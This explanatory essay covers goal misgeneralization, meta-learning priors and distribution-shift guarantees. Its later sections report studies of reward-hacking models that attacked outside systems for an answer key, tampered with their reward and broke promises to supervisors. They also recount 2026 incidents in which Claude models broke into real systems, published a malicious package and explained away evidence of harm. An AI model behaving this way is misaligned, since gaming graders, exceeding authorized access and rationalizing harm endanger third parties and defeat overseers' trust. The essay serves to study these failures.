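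Similar changes worked in the coin game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The second result is more encouraging because the test positions went well beyond those in training. But Shah and colleagues caution that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety.

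A designer may include the right cases but make them too rare to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with this problem by letting an adversary choose the training levels. Regret is the return that a policy misses on a task:

regret(π, θ) = (highest possible expected return on θ) − V(π, θ)

The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the policy learns to keep the highest regret low. Suppose a substitute goal earns the full reward of 1 on ordinary levels and nothing on the 1% of levels that distinguish it from the true goal. Under random sampling, a policy that pursues the substitute goal loses only 0.01 of reward on average, which training may never correct. But the policy's regret on the distinguishing levels is 1, so the adversary will pick those levels often. If it raises their share to 50%, the average loss rises to 0.5.

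In the experiments, the adversary chose distinguishing levels disproportionately often, except with one method of estimating regret in the game of keys and chests. In each environment, adversarial training prevented goal misgeneralization at some proportions of distinguishing levels where random sampling did not. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. Reweighting cannot help if the adversary has no distinguishing levels to choose from.

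This remedy would also change a meta-trained learner's prior, because the learner gets its prior from the training distribution, which the adversary alters. Suppose 1% of real partners are unreliable and the adversary raises their share in training to 50%. The ideal learner would then abandon its partner after a single penalty, and would often be wrong to do so.

### Asking for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask for help rather than correcting its faulty goal. They trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

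In five versions of the method, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. All five versions did better than the agent without help, even when requests were rare. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, which was the situation that was new.

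A standard anomaly detector, which compares what the agent observes with what it observed in training, barely improved on the five uncertainty methods when applied to the raw image. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. A much simpler rule, asking the mentor for help at random moments, significantly outperformed the five uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detector. It probably did well because it brought in the mentor before the agent had gone wrong.

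To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A real designer could not do this, because the test conditions would be unknown. Both policies far outperformed the other methods, and even the mentor playing alone. The one that saw the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other, which saw only the first agent's internal representation, asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

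Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's representation probably leaves out the coin. If so, no measure of that agent's uncertainty could have detected the misplaced coin, because the network would represent that level much like any other. The sphere agent's network might similarly fail to represent its penalties, but a separate program could detect the problem without using the network. It would only need to count penalties and request help after, say, three in a row while the agent stayed close to its partner.

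## What matching the Bayes-optimal agent in training guarantees under a changed task distribution

The sphere agent had never trained with a partner that was always wrong, so its high training scores did not guarantee how it would behave with one. Many changes after training are milder, such as familiar tasks appearing in different proportions or a few new tasks appearing among them. Matching the Bayes-optimal agent in training gives some protection against these milder changes, and we can calculate how much.

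### A guarantee for small changes

Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of tasks. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no tasks in common. If a new kind of task makes up exactly 1% of the trials under Q and the other tasks keep their relative proportions, TV is 0.01.

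As before, V(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in task θ. Its average under P is

J_P(π) = Σ P(θ) · V(π, θ), with the sum running over all tasks θ

and J_Q(π) is the same average under Q. Suppose a trial has H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and B, so that V(π, θ) lies between 0 and H·B. Going from P to Q moves a share TV of the probability from some tasks to others, and this can change a policy's average return by at most H·B·TV.

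Let π be the learner, and let π_P and π_Q be the Bayes-optimal policies for the two distributions. If the learner is within d of optimal in training, then:

1. J_Q(π) ≥ J_P(π) − H·B·TV, because the change of distribution costs the learner at most H·B·TV.
2. J_P(π) ≥ J_P(π_P) − d, because the learner is within d of optimal on P.
3. J_P(π_P) ≥ J_P(π_Q), because no policy does better on P than π_P.
4. J_P(π_Q) ≥ J_Q(π_Q) − H·B·TV, because the change of distribution also affects π_Q by at most H·B·TV.

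Together they give

J_Q(π) ≥ J_Q(π_Q) − (d + 2·H·B·TV)

The proof is elementary. It uses nothing about neural networks or Bayes' rule, only the fact that the learner scores well on P.

With 20 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a total variation distance of 0.01, the second term is 0.4, while the maximum return is 20. The first term can be much smaller. On the 20-step bandits of Mikulik and colleagues, the trained networks were within about 0.01 of their benchmark, so a 1% change in the task distribution could matter more than the remaining training error.

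The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a learner must choose one of two doors at the start of a 20-step trial and cannot go back. Each step gives a reward of 1 behind the good door and 0 behind the bad one. In training, each door is good half the time, so always taking the left door is Bayes-optimal. If the left door is later good only 49% of the time, this learner averages a reward of 9.8 per trial and the best policy averages 10.2, a loss of exactly 0.4.

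The guarantee is useless for large changes, including when the two distributions do not overlap. Once TV reaches 0.5, the second term is 20, which is the most the learner could lose.

### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound that looks similar but is much weaker. They study Thompson sampling, which draws one task at random from its posterior before each pull and chooses the best arm for that task. If its prior is at distance TV from the true distribution, it loses at most

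2 · H² · TV · B

compared with Thompson sampling that has the correct prior. Here B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. With the same numbers as before, this bound is 8 instead of 0.4.

The extra factor of H comes from small differences that add up over the steps. On average, the posteriors of the two samplers differ by at most 2·TV, so at each step the chance that the wrong prior leads to a different choice is at most 2%. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one different choice is at most 40%. A different choice could lose the whole return of 20, so the expected loss is at most 40% of 20, or 8.

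The bound is tight up to constants in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for long trials with many more arms than steps, some pairs of priors that are very close together produce a loss of about H²·TV/2. A bandit with thousands of arms and 20 pulls shows how this can happen. In 99% of tasks, one good arm gives a reward of 1, and a "signpost" arm gives a tiny reward that reveals which arm is good. In the other 1%, there is no good arm and the signpost is the best choice. At each pull, Thompson sampling with the correct prior has about a 1% chance of drawing one of these rare tasks and trying the signpost. In an ordinary task, it then learns which arm is good, which adds about 1.8 to its average reward per trial. With a prior that omits the rare tasks, it never tries the signpost and almost never finds the good arm.

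A Bayes-optimal agent would pull the signpost first under either prior, because it accounts for the value of the information. Omitting the odd tasks from its prior would therefore barely reduce its performance. Thompson sampling is not optimal even for its own prior, so the third inequality in the proof does not apply to it. If the odd tasks never occurred, Thompson sampling would do better with the prior that wrongly included them.

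Simchowitz and colleagues found a similar weakness in an experiment with 20 arms, ten pulls and 16 possible tasks. Four of the arms quickly identified the task but never gave much reward, and Thompson sampling never pulled them, even with the correct prior. The knowledge gradient algorithm, which looks one step ahead for informative choices, pulled them first. With the correct prior, it collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling.

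The paper's theorem covers a wider class of "n-Monte Carlo" algorithms. An algorithm is n-Monte Carlo if a change in its posterior changes its action probabilities by at most n times as much, measured in total variation. Any algorithm that bases each choice on n random draws from its posterior qualifies. Thompson sampling has n = 1, and the general bound is n times the bound for Thompson sampling. The knowledge gradient algorithm in the paper's experiment has a proven n of 4,600, so its bound is informative only if TV is below about 1 in 92,000.

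Not every Bayesian algorithm belongs to the class. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always pulls a certain arm if its prior assigns any probability to a task where that arm is best. Raising this probability from zero to one in a billion would change every choice it makes. An exactly Bayes-optimal agent is also outside the class, because it can switch completely from one arm to another when its posterior crosses a threshold. It is still safe, because the two arms have almost equal expected value under its posterior near the threshold.

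For very long trials, a much weaker condition is often enough. If the prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true task some positive probability, the evidence will eventually correct it. A short trial may end before that happens. Suppose the trick-coin learner had given a bias of 0.8 a prior probability of one in a million instead of zero. Each flip of such a coin gives on average 0.28 bits of evidence against a fair coin, so it would take about 72 flips for the learner's posterior to give the two equal probability.

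### What an average hides

The quantity d in the guarantee is an average over the training tasks, so it can be small even when the learner fails badly on a rare task. Suppose a learner performs perfectly on every task except one that appears once in 10,000 trials, where it loses 10 units of reward each time. Its average loss is 10/10,000 = 0.001, a tenth of the gap that Mikulik and colleagues considered negligible. A test of 500 trials has about a 5% chance of including that task at all.

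If the task later makes up 1% of trials, the average loss rises to 0.1, which is within the guarantee of about 0.4. If it makes up half of them, the average loss is 5. The guarantee still holds, but only because it allows the maximum possible loss when the task distribution changes that much.

The calculation can also understate the possible loss if the cap on rewards is too low. Setting B = 1 assumes that no step can lose more than 1 unit. If a mistake in a new kind of task could destroy something worth 1,000 units, B would have to be at least 1,000, and a TV of 0.01 would allow an average loss of 400 units.

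### Why a bound on return is not a bound on goals

Suppose the technician from the number-and-light example reverses the light in 1% of trials. With ten pulls per trial, the guarantee allows an average loss of up to 0.2 per trial. The number agent loses nothing. The light agent seeks the worse arm in every affected trial, but its average loss is at most 0.1 because these trials are rare. Both agents satisfy the guarantee, even though they seek different arms whenever the light is reversed. If the technician reverses the light in every trial, the total variation distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer constrains either agent.

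Robust alignment has to persist outside the training distribution, where the guarantee no longer applies. Within that distribution, the guarantee limits the average loss a wrong goal can cause, which is valuable, but it does so by limiting how often the learner encounters situations in which its goal matters.

### Agents that stay competent under many changes

Drawing a stronger conclusion requires assuming more than good performance on one distribution. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent performs well under a very large set of changes to the distribution and ask what it must have learned.

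Suppose the environment is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A change of distribution is an intervention that fixes or transforms some variables and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The agent makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. If the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then, except in some finely tuned cases, one can recover from its choices the entire causal network that influences the utility, including parts the agent cannot observe. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can still recover an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

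The proof relies on the mixtures of interventions at which the agent switches actions. For example, suppose treatment A is better than treatment B under one intervention and worse under another. If the agent switches from B to A when the first intervention has a 20% chance and the second an 80% chance, A's advantage under the first must be four times its disadvantage under the second. With enough of these switching points, one can work out the probabilities in the network. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent has to model how the utility's causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on upstream.

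The theorem also shows why good performance in training may not be enough for robustness. Suppose a network learns to diagnose a disease from a fever. Its training records might fit equally well whether the disease causes the fever or the fever causes the disease. If patients later take a drug that suppresses fevers, the right diagnosis depends on which causes which. No learner could determine this from the records without further assumptions or data from other conditions.

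The premise is demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge. They also assume the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes their result more general, since an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much. Their proof covers only decisions that do not influence the variables the utility depends on, which excludes tasks like moving through a maze. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

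For the question of goals, the most important assumption is that the utility function is known and fixed. A switching point shows only a combination of probabilities and payoffs, as with the high-stakes learner and the confident learner. Richens and Everitt can extract the probabilities because they already know the payoffs. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables, so an agent with the wrong goal could use such a model just as well.

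### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes of goal instead of changes in the environment. Its agent receives a goal as input, observes the whole state of its environment, and succeeds almost as often as possible on goals with up to n steps. The paper proves that one can recover an approximate model of what each action does from the agent's choices.

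To extract the model, they give the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a switch opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can succeed by moving left first and then seeing the door open at most k times in n attempts, or by moving right first and then seeing it open more than k times. The first move reveals which outcome the agent's policy treats as more likely. If it moves right for values of k up to about 30 out of 50 and left for higher ones, the probability is around 0.6. The error in an estimated probability p is at most

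√( 2 · p · (1 − p) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For p = 0.5 and n = 51, this is 0.1 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. The model becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer goals. An agent that is competent only at goals for the very next step need not have a model at all, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract one from its choices.

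The experiments tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's premise. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as goals got longer, at about the rate the theory predicts.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result, which infers an agent's world model from its policy and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and a world model. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the agent's model therefore cannot use their theorem to find the goal.

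An RL² bandit player cannot observe its latent task, so the 2025 theorem does not cover it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to hidden states, random policies and agents that do well only on average. In this setting, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If two histories call for opposite bets, each with a clear advantage, but leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent must bet badly after at least one of them. An agent with low average loss must therefore distinguish such histories in memory, which helps to explain why the memories of trained networks resemble Bayesian beliefs.

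This argument is stronger when the bets occur more often. If the agent wins each correct bet at least 75% of the time and confuses the two histories in a fraction q of the tests, its average loss must be at least q/3, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. For q = 1/10,000, this is only about 0.00003, so the problem of the rare task arises again. If q is zero, the agent loses nothing by confusing them. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. This limit applies here because training never tests the distinction between following the number and following the light.

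### When several goals fit the training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this limit as a formal result about goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the two functions differ greatly outside those distributions, and the training method may produce any agent that is fully capable on them, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong function outside training.

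The main example is an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the AI could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is. It also depends on the training method having no bias toward any of the equally capable agents. Real training does have such biases, as the experiments with colored lines and gems showed, so a designer who understood them might be able to rule out the wrong goal.

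Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in its training population. Treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. One causal model that fits all the training data implies that treatment 1 will help 80% of these patients and treatment 0 only 20%. Another fits equally well but implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose without knowing which model it has learned.

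Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out certain choices under some changes, especially after seeing the agent perform well in several environments. If the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Data from the new setting can narrow the possibilities. They also consider an agent that has learned a substitute for the intended utility. If nothing links the two, an observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices in a new setting. A known correlation lets the observer infer something, but in the medical example even a 90% link was too weak to exclude either treatment.

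### Training for the worst case

Designers can also train for the worst case instead of the average. If a policy's regret is at most ε on every task in some set, its average regret is at most ε for every distribution over that set, however far that distribution is from the training one, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Worst-case training also counts a rare task's regret of 10 units in full, even if the task would add only 0.001 to the average. The minimax-regret experiments with mazes and keys used such an objective.

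In Alver and Precup's ten-pull bandit, always trying the left arm first is Bayes-optimal in training, but it has a regret of 1 whenever the right arm is good. Choosing the first arm at random has the same average reward in training and an expected regret of 0.5 on both tasks. If the right arm is the good one in every trial after training, the random policy has half the expected regret of the left-first policy.

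In some games, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible. In the game with two doors, every policy has a regret of at least 10 for one of the doors, because it has to choose before it learns anything. A worst-case guarantee also covers only the chosen set of tasks. If the light works correctly in all of them, the number agent and the light agent have the same regret on every task.

### Detecting a change

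A learner that could recognize a change in its tasks might adapt or ask for help. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which change, if any, has occurred. (A POMDP is a planning problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state.) The paper shows that the value of the best plan still has the mathematical form that standard planning methods need, so these methods can be extended to this larger problem.

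A meta-trained learner could acquire a similar ability, but only for the kinds of change included in its training. Gwern's network, for example, recovers when the arms swap.

A separate monitor could look for changes absent from training, but it can miss them if it only measures the learner's prediction loss. After its first tail, the trick-coin learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip, so its log-loss is exactly 1 bit per flip whether the coin is fair or has a bias of 0.8. An alarm based on that loss would never go off, but a simple count of heads would soon reveal the bias.

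Small changes in the task distribution take longer to detect. A monitor needs on the order of 10,000 trials to tell whether a task makes up 50% or 51% of trials, even if it can identify every task perfectly. The elementary guarantee is useful here because a near-optimal learner can lose only a little on average while such a change goes unnoticed. Large changes are easier to detect, but a single bad trial may cause harm before then.

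Detecting the change also does not settle what the goal is. A monitor that compares the number with the light would detect reversed wiring after a single pull. It could not determine which of the two to trust, but it could stop the learner and call the technician.

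## Whether the analysis carries over to large language models

A large language model adapts to what it reads without changing its weights, as the inner learner of an RL² network does. If a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, the model can often solve a new example, which is called in-context learning. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on many tasks. The questions about priors and goals therefore also apply to language models, but they are harder to answer than for a bandit player.

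### What changes with language models

Pretraining, the first stage, uses the log-loss to train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Let θ be the hidden source of a document, such as its author, subject and genre. The derivation for coins then applies with sources in place of coins, and a prompt is evidence about the source, as in the experiments of Genewein and colleagues.

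However, nobody knows the distribution of sources, so no one can calculate an exact solution and compare the model with it. Mikulik and colleagues were able to do both for their small networks.

Later stages of training also change the weights. Developers usually train the pretrained network on sample conversations and then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. Each stage has its own data and score, so the finished model may not be optimal by any single stage's score, and its implicit prior may not match any single stage's data.

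Reward also works differently for language models. In a typical programming task, a grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) runs tests after the model has finished, and the score goes to the outer algorithm but seldom to the model. This is closer to Leike's reward-free setting than to RL², since the model has to infer the reward rule from the instructions and any other information available to it. But unlike an agent trained only on bandit tasks, the model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its own reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a tendency to predict what the grader will accept without first having to teach the model what a grader is.

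### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. If a Bayesian believes that the order of some coin flips carries no information, its forecast for the next flip must equal its forecast for any later flip. Take the uniform learner after one head. It gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. For the flip after that, it has to average over both results of the next one:

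2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

This equality is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues showed several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a sequence of 50 coin flips and had them continue it. When the models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, violations were more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

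Longer sequences are a harder test because the chance of a lapse grows with each flip. If there is a 1% chance at each flip that a model will stop treating the text as a series of coin flips, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues based their main conclusions on short sequences.

The test also assumes that a Bayesian model would ignore order, but a model pretrained on real text has good reason not to. Suppose a learner considers a sequence equally likely to come from a fair coin or from someone who alternates heads and tails and is equally likely to start with either. After heads-tails-heads, Bayes' rule gives the alternating source a probability of 0.8. The learner then forecasts heads with probability 0.1 on the next flip and 0.9 on the one after. These forecasts violate the martingale property even though the learner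 follows Bayes' rule exactly. A violation therefore rules out a Bayesian learner that treats the flips as interchangeable, but not one with a broader prior.

According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), when the property holds, one can associate a hidden variable and a posterior with the model's forecasts, even though its training did not specify such a variable. This is why Aswadi and colleagues could recover a prior from the sequences their transformer generated. If a language model's forecasts drift as it generates text, the same procedure may not recover a meaningful prior.

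*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) attributes the failure to how models handle order. It argues that models match Bayesian predictions only on average over different orderings of the same context, so a single ordering can give a poor forecast even if the average is right.

The most favorable results come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior, the exact probabilities of each experimental result and the results so far, and the model had to state the posterior. Without reasoning, the models soon diverged from Bayes' rule, and by the end they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. Modern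 models that reasoned first came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian.

These models can evidently apply Bayes' rule to a prior they are given, which is different from having a known prior of their own. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for two mutually exclusive events, for example, are inconsistent, because someone who held them would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. When the researchers asked the questions in separate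 conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and type of question. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini's rate of inconsistency fell to 10%, and Gemma was inconsistent in only one of 30 cases. So a model can be nearly coherent within a context without having a single prior across contexts.

### Whether models follow the grader or the intended goal

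Earning reward and doing the task are the same in a bandit problem, but they can differ in programming. If a grader checks only whether a program passes certain tests, a model may learn to write programs that pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarizes this influential result and describes an independent reproduction that used other models and environments, because outsiders do not know enough about Anthropic's training to tell how general the effect is.

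*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments they knew were vulnerable to hacking. In simulated evaluations, the resulting model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key and tampered with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. The model they started from never carried out unauthorized attacks.

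The researchers say the trained model seeks reward on the current episode, and they found no sign that it sought reward beyond that. This closely resembles the return view, in which nothing after the end of a trial counts. But when there was no clear grader, or no misbehavior that would score well, the model appeared aligned. A goal of earning reward gives no guidance when there is no reward to earn, so other dispositions must have determined the model's behavior in those cases. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioral tests would hardly show that anything was wrong with this model.

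Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a more direct test. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behavior changed too:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of programming and the developer prefers the opposite.
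2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which mentioned neither preference.
4. They measured how much more often a copy used a style when the grader was supposed to prefer it than when the developer was.

The documents must describe opposing preferences, because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style it had learned was required by European law, because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law.

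The researchers applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming evaluations, grew during training. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Compared with the reverse, the first pair of beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later.

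To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the models did not always recall the planted beliefs in more complex tasks.

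The experiment changes beliefs and leaves the rest of the training alone, which is needed to separate a prior from an objective. It is strong evidence against the idea that the late o3 version had only fixed habits in these tasks. However, it doesn't favor the return view over the inferred-reward view. The grader's rule is the current task's reward rule, so a model that works out what the grader rewards and acts on it fits both views. The experiment does separate the grader's rule from the developer's intention.

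Several goals would also produce the same result. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a model's goal might be for each of its actions to receive strong reinforcement, or for people to deploy it, and that these goals are plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking. A model could also please its grader to protect some further goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers this less likely for current models, and suggests that they mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself.

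*Demand characteristics* offers a different account, in which pretraining teaches models how AI experiments work but gives them no drive towards reward. That could explain why a model recognizes what a grader will reward. It does not by itself explain why o3 sided with the grader more as its reinforcement learning went on, so this later training probably added something to that knowledge.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

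Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a security company's database.

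In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, by continuing with their task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It could not identify a single root cause and engaged METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

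To measure the bias, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model in the incident had been told in its prompt that it was offline, and even an ideal Bayesian would take that into account.

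One interpretation is that training had given the model a strong prior that its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic similarly suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. But a strong prior alone would not be enough to sustain the belief. Suppose the model gave a real internet a probability of one in a million, and each piece of evidence was twice as likely if the internet was real. After 20 independent pieces, the two possibilities would be about equally likely, and this run lasted for almost 1,900 actions. To keep believing that it was in a simulation, the model would also need to believe that the simulation was complete enough to produce the same evidence. Another model in the incidents did decide that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

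Two of the incidents don't fit this interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the investigators replayed part of the incident with added evidence that the company was real, the model was about as likely to act against it as before. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of such actions from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise.

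Even for Mythos 5, a confident belief in a simulation is hard to tell apart from a low concern about harm. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 and that a model proceeds whenever the expected cost of real harm is below 1. The two models in this table start with the same expected cost:

| | Confident that it is in a simulation | Little concerned about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that the system is real | 1% | 45% |
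| Cost of harm if it is real | 50 | 1.1 |
| Expected cost at first | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost after evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| Expected cost once certain | 50 | 1.1 |

At first both models proceed. After the new evidence, only the model that cares little about harm continues, and it stops once it is certain. Mythos 5 behaved more like that model. At one point in the replays, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route when a line of output explicitly stated that a host was on the public internet. This comparison favors low concern about harm, but not decisively, because Mythos 5 may have dismissed the stronger evidence as part of a more elaborate simulation.

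The model's answers to questions are also difficult to reconcile with a fixed prior, because it often revised its stated beliefs to fit its plan. A Bayesian would have revised the plan instead. In some replays, Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm, and the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

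Momentum is another possible cause. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The reminder was still true after three turns, so the model's own activity in between apparently weakened its effect.

The models may also have continued because they lacked an acceptable way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model that believed it was in a sealed replica lost its original target when the exercise shut that machine down. When the investigators replayed the run from that point and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns every time.

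Reward hacking could have taught models to pursue success by any means. Anthropic suspects that it is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a test's restricted environment. In a simplified simulation of an attack by another company's model, none of eight released Claude models attacked the outside service, while a version trained to hack rewards did in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce similar behavior, but it doesn't show that the training caused the incidents.

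The training records contain only limited evidence that reinforcement learning directly rewarded Mythos 5 for using simulation as an excuse. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by calling its surroundings simulated, and this became less common as training went on. But a prior in favor of simulations could arise without such excuses earning reward, simply because so many training tasks really were simulated.

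A more informative experiment changed the training tasks. Anthropic had removed some alignment tasks from the training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. In one kind of alignment task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The investigators later continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, using a wider range of alignment tasks. It averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. The tasks with obstacles were modified versions of existing training environments, so they presumably gave the model little new reason to expect to be working on real systems. They did change the reward for stopping, which suggests that the model's interpretation of the evidence depended partly on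 which actions training had rewarded.
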